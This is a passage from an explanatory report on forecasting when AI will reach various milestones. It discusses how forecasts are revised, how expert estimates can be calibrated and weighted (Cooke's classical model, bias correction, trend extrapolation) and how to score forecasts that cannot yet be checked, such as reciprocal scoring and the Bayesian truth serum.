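This rule doesn't apply to median dates, which naturally move later the longer an event fails to happen. Suppose that at the end of 2020 a forecaster thinks a threshold is equally likely to be reached in any year from 2021 to 2060, so the median is 2040. If the threshold still hasn't been reached at the end of 2030, and the forecaster only rules out the ten years that have passed, the median moves to 2045.

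The chance of arrival by 2040 has meanwhile fallen from 50% to 33%. This fall was not predictable in 2020, because there was a 25% chance that the threshold would arrive by 2030, in which case the probability would have risen to 100%. The average is unchanged:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33.3% = 50%

People can observe only that AGI has not yet arrived, and each year without it would by itself move a forecaster's median later. A forecaster whose median stays at 2040 for ten years has therefore come to expect faster progress.

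### Revisions by groups

The surveys of AI researchers provide the longest series. (The HLMI question asks about every task and the FAOL question about every occupation.)

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved earlier with every revision, although the passage of time alone should have moved it later. This is some evidence that the earlier surveys were biased toward late dates. But there were only three revisions, and the FAOL date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022.

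The large jump in 2023 also looks smaller when expressed as a probability. Respondents to the 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, and respondents in 2023 gave 50%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and raising a probability by 17 percentage points in response could be rational. Different people also answered each survey, so some of the change may reflect who replied.

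LEAP avoids that last problem by questioning the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in summer 2025, and again nine months later, to rate on a ten-level scale how important AI would be by 2040. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

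An expected level for a fixed year shouldn't drift predictably, so the series suits the test better than median dates do. Most answers moved little. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more and 11% fell by more. If each person were equally likely to move either way, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as this one, roughly 40 people to 29, about one time in five. All the participants had also seen the same news, which weakens the evidence further.

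### Revisions by individuals

Several individual forecasters moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecasts show the pattern most clearly:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* scenario: superintelligence during 2027 |
| December 2025 | Model's published medians: Automated Coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median: Automated Coder in late 2029 |
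| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median: Automated Coder in mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors: Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, says the December model pushed the forecast back by about four years, and attributes the delay to limits the older model had neglected, such as electricity, data centre construction and chip supply. Events had also lagged behind the scenario, and the AI Futures Project first calculated that they moved at 65% of its pace in 2025. At that rate, the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026 newer data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%.

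A forecast's median can move later without every probability falling. In 2025 Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress had not been unusually fast. Greenblatt also saw a reasonable case for raising the chance of reaching it by 2033, since the steady trend in time horizons now seemed more trustworthy, but didn't think this outweighed the evidence against early dates.

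TheZvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the revisions in November 2026 look more like a correction of earlier bias. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid acceleration, so TheZvi thinks people who changed their minds only after METR's report should have done so months before. Anthropic, for example, had put its speed-up at 1.5x or more six weeks earlier. If forecasters ignored that figure, part of their later revision was predictable. Waiting was still defensible, because Anthropic was describing itself and METR was an outside investigator. TheZvi also worries that some forecasters then overreacted, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

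### Augenblick and Rabin's movement test

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that can detect overreaction as well as drift. For a probability *p* that a forecaster revises several times, it compares two quantities:

movement = sum of (new *p* − old *p*)² over all revisions

uncertainty reduction = first *p* × (1 − first *p*) − last *p* × (1 − last *p*)

For a rational forecaster, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average. In the example above, where 50% becomes either 100% or 33.3%, the average movement is 0.25 × 0.5² + 0.75 × 0.167² = 0.083. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 and falls to an average of 0.167, also a reduction of 0.083. Too much movement suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news, and too little suggests underreaction.

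Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, lowers it to 30% after a slow year and raises it to 55% after a fast one. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.1025, while uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), falls by only 0.0025. This gap would be strong evidence of overreaction if it recurred across many unrelated questions, but it proves little in one series because a rational forecaster will sometimes receive bad news followed by good news.

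The published series of AI forecasts are barely adequate for the test. The test requires the probability of the same event by the same date at every revision, but most forecasters publish a median date, often for a milestone that changes from one update to the next. The researcher surveys have four data points from different samples, and LEAP's question about AI's importance has two. Averaging across people also hides changes in individual forecasts when some people raise theirs and others lower them.

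Adding forecasters helps less than it seems to, because a single report, such as METR's in November, can shift nearly all their forecasts at once. A reviewer would need about 85 independent revisions for an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster whose revisions went earlier 65% of the time, even if a rational forecaster's revisions were equally likely to go either way. Counting how many revisions go each way can also mislead, because a rational forecaster who expects a rare breakthrough will lower the probability slightly in most years and raise it sharply in a few.

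## Correcting estimates with questions whose answers are known

Experts in other fields have estimated many quantities that were later measured, so their errors are easier to study than errors in AI forecasts. The ranges they gave were usually too narrow, whether or not their central estimates were biased in one direction. Analysts have developed several ways to use these past errors to correct new estimates.

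### Records from other fields

Physicists who measure a constant, such as the speed of light, publish a standard deviation with the result. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared old values with later ones and found that the published uncertainties consistently understated the real errors. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that between about 10% and 40% of new measurements fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old value, when only about 2% should have. Correcting this would require larger stated uncertainties, because moving every estimate up or down would leave them too small.

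People who estimate from judgement also give ranges that are too narrow. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that 20% to 45% of true values typically fall outside ranges meant to contain 98% of them. They also describe nearly 400 forecasts of American energy demand in 1990, which the US Department of Energy published in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The curve that fits the errors puts almost half of them more than two standard deviations from the forecast, when only 5% should be that far away. This assumes that the department meant its ranges to have a 68% chance of containing the result, which it didn't specify. The 1987 forecasts were generally more accurate than the 1983 ones, but their ranges were also narrower, so they were no better calibrated.

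Weather forecasters are a well-known exception. They make many similar forecasts and soon learn whether they were right, whereas someone who forecasts high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) may wait decades to find out.

Forecasts of energy technology show a directional bias as well as overconfidence. In 2015, researchers asked wind experts for a median forecast of future costs, a low forecast that costs had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high forecast that they had a 10% chance of exceeding. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compared these forecasts with actual costs. By 2019, costs had fallen by 28% to 36% for onshore wind and 28% to 49% for offshore wind. Both declines were far larger than the median expert had predicted even in the low-cost forecast.

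Interest rates and material prices helped to lower costs, and the survey had told the experts to ignore both, but for onshore wind this explains a gap of only about 5% of the cost. Wiser and colleagues suggest that the experts also underestimated competition between suppliers and how quickly turbines would grow. The experts who came closest had expected lower costs and given wider ranges. The kind of organisation an expert worked for made no difference to accuracy.

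*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* finds that experts and statistical models both tended to underestimate progress across six energy technologies. For five of the six, the median cost forecasts for 2019 were higher than the actual cost, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The models' 90% ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

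Batteries are a more extreme case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, in which battery prices fall to around $100 per kilowatt-hour by 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024.

These records resemble the low forecasts of AI test scores, but they are weak evidence that experts always expect technology to improve too slowly. Researchers can check costs only for technologies that people went on to build, so the records favour successes. The six technologies were also affected by some of the same causes, such as government support for clean energy. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, forecasters expected too much progress in hydrogen and carbon capture.

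### Cooke's classical model

If some experts are more accurate than others, an analyst can give their estimates more weight. The best-tested way to do this is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the 1980s. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Each expert answers the questions of interest and some seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. The seed questions should come from the expert's own field, because accuracy on general knowledge is a poor guide to accuracy in that field.

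For every question, the expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest number, a 45% chance of falling between the lowest and the middle, a 45% chance of falling between the middle and the highest, and a 5% chance of falling above the highest. These numbers therefore create four bins. The analyst counts how many true answers fall into each bin and measures the mismatch:

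T = 2N × [sum over the four bins of s × ln(s ÷ p)]

Here N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers in a bin, and p is the expected share. An empty bin adds zero. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. This is roughly the chance of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the expert's probabilities were right and the questions were independent.

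An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The information score for a question is

sum over the four bins of p × ln(p ÷ r)

where r is the share of the whole plausible range that the bin covers. The analyst averages this over the seed questions and multiplies it by the calibration score. An expert's weight is proportional to the product, but experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out all these formulas.

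Suppose two experts forecast an AI's scores on ten tests, each marked from 0 to 100. For simplicity, each expert gives the same three quantiles for every test, and the plausible range is always 0 to 100. The true scores are 15, 38, 42, 46, 49, 52, 60, 65, 72 and 88.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles | 20, 50, 80 | 35, 45, 55 |
| True scores in each bin (expected: 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5) | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
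| T | 0.89 | 12.35 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0063 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.187 | 0.0072 |
| Weight | 96% | 4% |

B's ranges are a third as wide as A's, so B's information score is five times higher. But four true scores lie above B's highest quantile, where 0.5 were expected, so B's calibration score is about 130 times lower. The median of the combined forecast is about 46 with equal weights and 49.5 with weights based on these two scores, which is closer to the true scores' median of 50.5.

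In this example the weighting reduces a directional bias, but only because A didn't share it. The combined median always lies between the lowest and highest individual medians, so if every expert forecasts too low, no choice of weights can raise it to the true value. The calibration score also doesn't show whether an expert tends to forecast too high or too low. An expert with four true scores below the lowest quantile and one above the highest (4, 3, 2, 1) would also score 0.0063.

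Small differences between good calibration scores mean very little. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) points out that a perfectly calibrated expert's calibration score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two such experts might score 0.8 and 0.4 by luck, and if their information scores were equal, the first would get twice the weight of the second.

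### Tests against equal weights

The early evidence for the classical model was weaker than it looked. Its performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the model's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights.

Cross-validation is a fairer test because the analyst sets the weights using some of the seed questions and scores the combined forecast on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. Performance weights did better in 26 of the studies on the held-out questions, compared with 32 when the same questions were used for both weighting and scoring. If the two methods were equally good,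 the chance of performance weights doing better in at least 26 studies would be about 0.1%. In a larger set of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights did better in 42.

Where performance weights beat equal weights, they did so through narrower ranges, not better calibration. On held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights (higher is better). A planner who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by a dangerous capability might reasonably prefer equal weights.

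The advantage also depends on having at least one very good expert. The combined score (calibration times information) was typically 2.0 times as high as with equal weights in studies where the model gave one expert all the weight, and 1.4 times as high in the others.

Other cross-validation studies have had mixed results. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke argue that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because experts who did badly on the missing question get too much weight in predicting it. The objection is fair, though Cooke is defending his own method.

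There is better evidence that some experts are consistently more accurate than others. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, which would make little difference if differences in performance were just luck. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones by far more than chance could explain. But ten questions may still be too few to measure each expert's accuracy well. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the resulting uncertainty about the weights as a problem that equal weights avoid.

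When the answers to seed questions depend on a shared cause, a well-calibrated expert can miss them all at once. In Calleo's simulations, the usual calibration score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts in a test that should have rejected 5%. In three real studies from the social sciences, 18 to 21 related seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

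The answers to seed questions about AI would probably be strongly correlated. Suppose a panel answers 20 questions about test scores, and a new training method then raises nearly all the scores. The most optimistic members will get most of the weight, whether they understood the method or always expect fast progress. Seed questions should therefore include practical effects and physical tasks, and should resolve in several years rather than all in one.

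Weighting helps most when a panel includes some poor forecasters. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to panels of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and weighting had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable.

### Correcting a shared error

If a panel's past forecasts have been too high or too low on average, an analyst can correct its next forecast to compensate. On the five tests in AI Digest's survey, for example, progress was on average about 15% greater than forecast (a mean log ratio of 0.138, with a standard error of 0.135). An analyst could multiply the next forecast gain by 1.15, but this would treat an average of only five results as exact.

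Shrinkage makes the correction smaller when the evidence is weak. The analyst first states a prior, meaning a belief about the bias before seeing the results. Suppose the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, which amounts to 95% confidence that the true ratio is between 0.68 and 1.48. If the errors are roughly normal, the best estimate is

0.138 × 0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.135²) = 0.138 × 0.687 = 0.095

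and e^0.095 is 1.10. If a model now scores 40% on some test and the panel expects 60%, the corrected forecast is 62%.

The correction is sensitive to the analyst's choices. A prior standard deviation of 0.5 would give a correction of 1.14, and might be more reasonable because the 2021 contest showed that much larger errors can happen. Keeping the original prior but using the starting scores from after OpenAI's o3 announcement would reduce the correction to 1.04.

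After the correction, the forecast for a single test is still very uncertain. The remaining uncertainty about the average bias is 0.11 on the log scale, and results on individual tests varied around their average with a standard deviation of 0.30. Together these give a standard deviation of about 0.32 (the square root of 0.11² + 0.30²). The 95% range for the actual gain is therefore 0.59 to 2.06 times the forecast gain, or a final score of 52% to 81%. The correction moves the forecast by only two points, so a realistic range is probably more useful to a planner than the correction itself.

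A correction learned from test scores can make a forecast of usefulness worse. In the trial of experienced programmers, machine-learning experts expected AI to cut task time by 38%, but tasks took 19% longer. Correcting the forecast by multiplying the expected saving by 1.10 raises it to 42% and increases the error from 57 percentage points to 61. In the laboratory trial, forecasters expected AI to raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, but the measured effect was −1.4 points. The same correction would raise the forecast to 16.5 points and the error from 16.4 to 17.9.

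A correction reduces the error only if it moves the forecast towards the result by less than twice the original error. Before using one, an analyst therefore needs evidence that the new forecast is biased in the same direction as the old ones. A correction learned from wind power, for example, would have made the tournament's hydrogen forecasts worse by lowering a predicted cost that was already too low. Past errors on similar tests are reasonable evidence about another test, but they are much weaker evidence about HLMI, because HLMI depends on usefulness as well as test performance.

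### Starting from a trend

A forecaster can also start from the past trend and depart from it only for a stated reason. For technology costs, the usual trend is Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested it and five other rules on 62 technologies by hindcasting (forecasting past costs from still earlier data), and found that Wright's law forecasts were the most accurate. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* uses similar methods, which researchers had tested on more than 50 technologies.

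The comparison of six energy technologies is more direct evidence because it tested forecasts based on trends against expert forecasts, and the trends generally did better. But according to CMCC, the study cautions against assuming that this holds for most technologies. Trends also fail when the pace of change shifts. Onshore wind costs fell two to four times as much per doubling as they had historically, so the old trend would have been about as wrong as the experts. Offshore wind had been getting more expensive, so its trend would have predicted rising costs when costs actually fell.

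AI forecasts depend heavily on which trend the forecaster picks. When LEAP's survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which matches the median expert's forecast. Doubling every four months would have raised it to about 6.4 hours. The panel may therefore have extrapolated sensibly from an outdated trend. Showing forecasters both trends and asking them to justify departing from the faster one would be an easy way to test this.

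Another approach is to ask experts about something they can judge more easily than future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each project must adapt them. Analysts then project the technology's costs from the cost trends of older technologies with similar ratings. For three energy technologies, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. An AI version might ask experts how easily a computer can check each kind of work, since AI has progressed quickly in mathematics and coding, where work is often easy to check. Researchers would first need to test whether such ratings predict progress.

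### Averaging and extremising

Averaging cancels errors that differ between experts and is one of the easiest methods to use. It worked well in the 2022 tournament, but the result depends on how the analyst averages. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely. Averaging the probabilities spreads the forecast across both ranges, which preserves the disagreement.

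Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of the 33 studies, the forecast made by averaging the ends fitted the seed answers so badly that a statistical test rejected it at the 5% level.

Asking for ranges can also improve the central estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to the true number, 200. Across 570 questions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from combining whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement came from combining whole distributions, and performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%. That 12% may be an overestimate, because the comparison appears to use the same questions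 to set the weights and measure the errors.

Extremising is a further adjustment that moves an averaged probability away from 50%. If each expert knows something that the others don't, the panel as a whole has more evidence than any member, and the average is too cautious. A common formula raises the odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

new odds = (old odds)^a

With *a* = 2, a forecast of 60% becomes 69% and a forecast of 30% becomes 16%. On AI Digest's three scored questions about OpenAI's risk levels, where every event happened, extremising improves the forecasts of 60% and 65% but makes the 30% one so much worse that the average Brier score rises from 0.26 to 0.29. Three questions are too few to show whether extremising works, but it always worsens the score when the average forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. It is also harder to justify when forecasters have all read the same news.

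The ordinary average, by contrast, gives little weight to very confident forecasts. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Adamczewski found that the ordinary average roughly matched a geometric mean of odds that treats every forecast below 10% as 10% and every forecast above 90% as 90%. Giving very confident forecasts little weight is sensible if those respondents were overconfident, but it discards useful information if they had good reasons for their confidence.

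### Training and asking in two wordings

Training may help with overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident despite strong incentives to be accurate, but Friedman thinks the problem can be addressed. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, also describe many technology forecasts as seriously overconfident. However, training people to give wider ranges won't correct a median forecast that is ten years too late.

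The way a survey presents its questions can also create errors. The 2015 wind survey showed respondents a default figure for current costs, which may have anchored their forecasts. The 2020 version required respondents to supply their own figure.

Asking a question in two wordings mainly helps detect a problem. In the 2023 survey, changing the format moved the forecast date for HLMI by 17 years, so a team that had used only one format would not have known how much its date depended on that choice.

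### Ranking the methods

The table ranks the methods by how well the evidence supports using them on forecasts of AI thresholds. The order is a judgement, because few studies have compared the methods directly.

| Method | Best evidence that it helps | Error it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Combine many experts' full distributions | Higher accuracy in the 2022 tournament and across 570 seed questions | Random error and overconfidence, but not a shared lean |
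| Start from a trend | Past forecasts for dozens of technologies | A shared lean, if the trend continues |
| Weight experts by past accuracy | Wins on held-out questions in 42 of 49 studies | Wide ranges, and a lean that only some experts have |
| Train forecasters and give them feedback | Good calibration among weather forecasters | Overconfidence |
| Correct for past errors | Five AI tests, with an average error about as large as its standard error | A shared lean, if the new question resembles the old ones |
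| Ask in two wordings | Large differences between answers, but no outcomes to score them | Errors that point in opposite directions |
| Extremise the average | A worse score on three AI questions | Excess caution, if experts have separate information |

Correcting for past errors ranks low even though it is the most direct remedy for a bias that every expert shares. Panels that answer questions about both test scores and practical uses every year would provide better evidence, because analysts could check whether errors on one kind of question predict errors on the other.

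## Scoring forecasts that cannot yet be checked

Seed questions and corrections for past errors both depend on known outcomes. They help with forecasts of HLMI only if accuracy on resolved questions carries over, and in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no clear link to long-run beliefs. Researchers who can't wait for an outcome can instead score forecasters against other people's judgements, or ask what an earlier, observable event would imply about the threshold.

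### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reward forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers is meant to encourage real research instead of guesses about what is popular. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if all the teams expect the others to strive for accuracy, they will naturally converge on the most accurate answer. But they can also converge on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if all three give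 the same number. They could win with a lazy answer of zero, with 100 million after a quick search, or with 500 million after careful modelling. Only the careful answer is stable if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the work, and expects careful work to lead to the same number. The method therefore depends on recruiting some conscientious people.

To test it, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group competed for accuracy prizes, another competed for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery. The table gives each group's typical error on a scale where zero is the control group's mean and lower is better. Seventeen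 superforecasters also took part, with prizes for accuracy.

| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both incentives did better than the lottery. They did about equally well for central forecasts (p = 0.40), but paying for accuracy worked slightly better when the researchers scored all five percentiles (p = 0.03).

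This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but the test was easy. The questions resolved within four weeks, and anyone could look up recent figures. The superforecasters on the panel were probably the 17 in the table, who were trying to predict real outcomes, so matching their forecasts also meant getting close to the truth. On a question about HLMI, each of the two groups would be predicting only the other group's forecasts.

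A second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies. Nobody can observe the deaths that a policy would have prevented, so Karger and colleagues paid each forecaster for matching the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the forecasters' view that stay-at-home orders were the most effective single policy.

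The forecasts of total deaths, which researchers could check, were too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000 (higher than the count used earlier to score the American expert surveys). The 2020 count was within the range the forecasters thought plausible, but for 2021 their median was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The teams had drawn on the same published models and news, so they could agree and still make the same mistake.

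People can also give the same number for incompatible reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters on its LEAP panel gave similar forecasts on most questions in late 2025 but disagreed deeply in their written reasons. Some thought that high company valuations and rapid data centre construction were a bubble. Others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without companies having to hire more people.

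### Why a shared bias survives

Karger and colleagues' mathematical model shows how reciprocal scoring handles error. Each forecaster cares to some extent about being right and to some extent about the prize, and therefore reports a weighted average:

forecast = (α × own best estimate + π × expected forecast of the others) ÷ (α + π)

Here α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, so errors are random and effort reduces them. If everyone's information instead leads them to expect a threshold ten years too late, both groups' forecasts will be ten years too late, but they will still match closely and win the prizes.

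When a prize rewards forecasters for matching each other, a forecaster who notices a shared bias has a reason to hide it. Suppose someone thinks AI will reach a threshold in 2035, expects the others to say 2050, and gives matching them four times as much weight as reporting the truth. That person will report (2035 + 4 × 2050) ÷ 5 = 2047. A larger prize makes people work harder, but it also moves the forecasts of a well-informed minority closer to the majority's.

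Karger and colleagues propose recruiting forecasters with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased. But superforecasters gave low probabilities to the AI test scores that occurred after the 2022 tournament, so a forecaster who knows this has a reason to expect them to predict AI thresholds too late. Karger and colleagues' remedy for private information, which is to use large teams, is more convincing. If each member of a 50-person team independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the team will miss it only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), so a forecaster who finds it can expect the other team to know it too.

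They also worry about laziness and collusion, and suggest keeping team membership anonymous and requiring people to explain their reasoning. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, though the differences were small, about 15% on average.

### How well experts know their peers

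Reciprocal scoring also requires people to know roughly what other forecasters think. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, tested this with 67 participants from several fields. They asked for the probability that someone would create a digital mind (a computer system capable of subjective experience) by 2040. They also asked participants to guess the median answer in their own field, and based part of the pay on the accuracy of that guess.

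| Group | People | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital-minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts guessed that their group's median belief was about 32%, which was 18 percentage points below the actual median of 50%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.01). If the survey had asked them only to predict one another, it would have reported the lower figure as the group's belief. The professional forecasters guessed too high, at twice the actual figure, but there were only seven of them.

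Caviola and Saad offer several explanations for the low guesses. Some participants may have thought they knew something their peers didn't. Social pressure may discourage people from admitting that they expect digital minds soon, which would make that view seem rarer than it is. People with that view may also have been more likely to take the survey, and participants may not have allowed for this. A tournament in which teams discuss their reasons might reduce these errors, but participants in this survey had no chance to discuss theirs.

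Skill at predicting peers is also weak evidence of skill at predicting AI. Caviola and Saad point out that a participant could do well just by working out who else was likely to be in the sample. They compared accuracy about peers with answers to about 50 other questions and found four correlations that were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

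### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, of MIT, proposed a way to reward honest answers without knowing the right one. The Bayesian truth serum asks each person to answer a multiple-choice question and to predict what share of people will choose each answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted:

answer score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share predicted)

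The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Each person also gets a score for predicting well, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise:

prediction score = sum over the answers of actual share × ln(own predicted share ÷ actual share)

Suppose 20% of a panel say that AI has crossed some threshold, and everyone had predicted that 10% would. Those who said "crossed" get ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = 0.69. Those who said "not crossed" get ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = −0.12. Everyone gets the same prediction score, 0.2 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) + 0.8 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8) = −0.04, so the totals are 0.65 and −0.16.

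Honesty is the best strategy because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone initially thinks that either 10% or 30% of the panel believe AI has crossed the threshold, with equal probability. By Bayes' rule, someone who believes it should expect 25% of the panel to believe it, while someone who doesn't should expect about 19%. The believer therefore expects "crossed" to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the panel predicts on average, which makes it the best answer to give. The argument requires a large panel whose members start with the same assumptions and expect the others to be honest.

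Some evidence suggests that the method works as intended. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested it mainly on questions about whether people recognised something, and Karger and colleagues cite another study in which it made answers to online surveys more honest. But experts who forecast AI thresholds may already be honest. If they sincerely expect HLMI later than it will arrive, the truth serum rewards them for reporting that belief.

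A later version is designed to identify the correct answer as well as the honest one. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists the 2017 paper by Prelec, Seung and McCoy that introduced it, along with applications to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If you ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people will wrongly say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg predict that many others will make this mistake. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and the rule selects it even if most people said yes.

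In the panel example, this rule gives the answer that AI had crossed the threshold, although 80% of the panel disagreed. That would be reasonable if the 20% had seen evidence that the rest hadn't. But the result would be the same if the 20% were enthusiasts and everyone had underestimated how many there were. The digital-minds survey illustrates the difficulty loosely, since it collected probabilities instead of votes. High probabilities were surprisingly common among the AI experts, and low ones among the professional forecasters, so the rule would raise the first group's forecast and lower the second's.

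The Bayesian truth serum can't detect an error that everyone shares and expects others to share. If 95% of a panel say a threshold is decades away and everyone predicted that share, that answer and the alternative both score ln(1) = 0, whether or not the 95% are right.

### Letting a panel settle the question

LEAP's question about AGI uses intersubjective resolution, in which a panel's later opinion decides the outcome. Unlike reciprocal scoring, this compares today's forecasts with judgements made after people have seen more evidence. A vote that AGI arrived earlier than the panel had forecast could reveal that its forecasts were too late, but not that the panel was wrong about what counts as AGI, because the forecasts are scored against the panel's own judgement.

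According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The published median date of 2050 assumes that they will, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 50%). On the same assumption, experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which is about 60% overall. A straight line between these points puts the overall 50% date around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from different questions, but it suggests that comparing 2050 directly with the 50% dates from surveys of AI researchers makes LEAP's experts seem to expect AGI about seven years earlier than they do.

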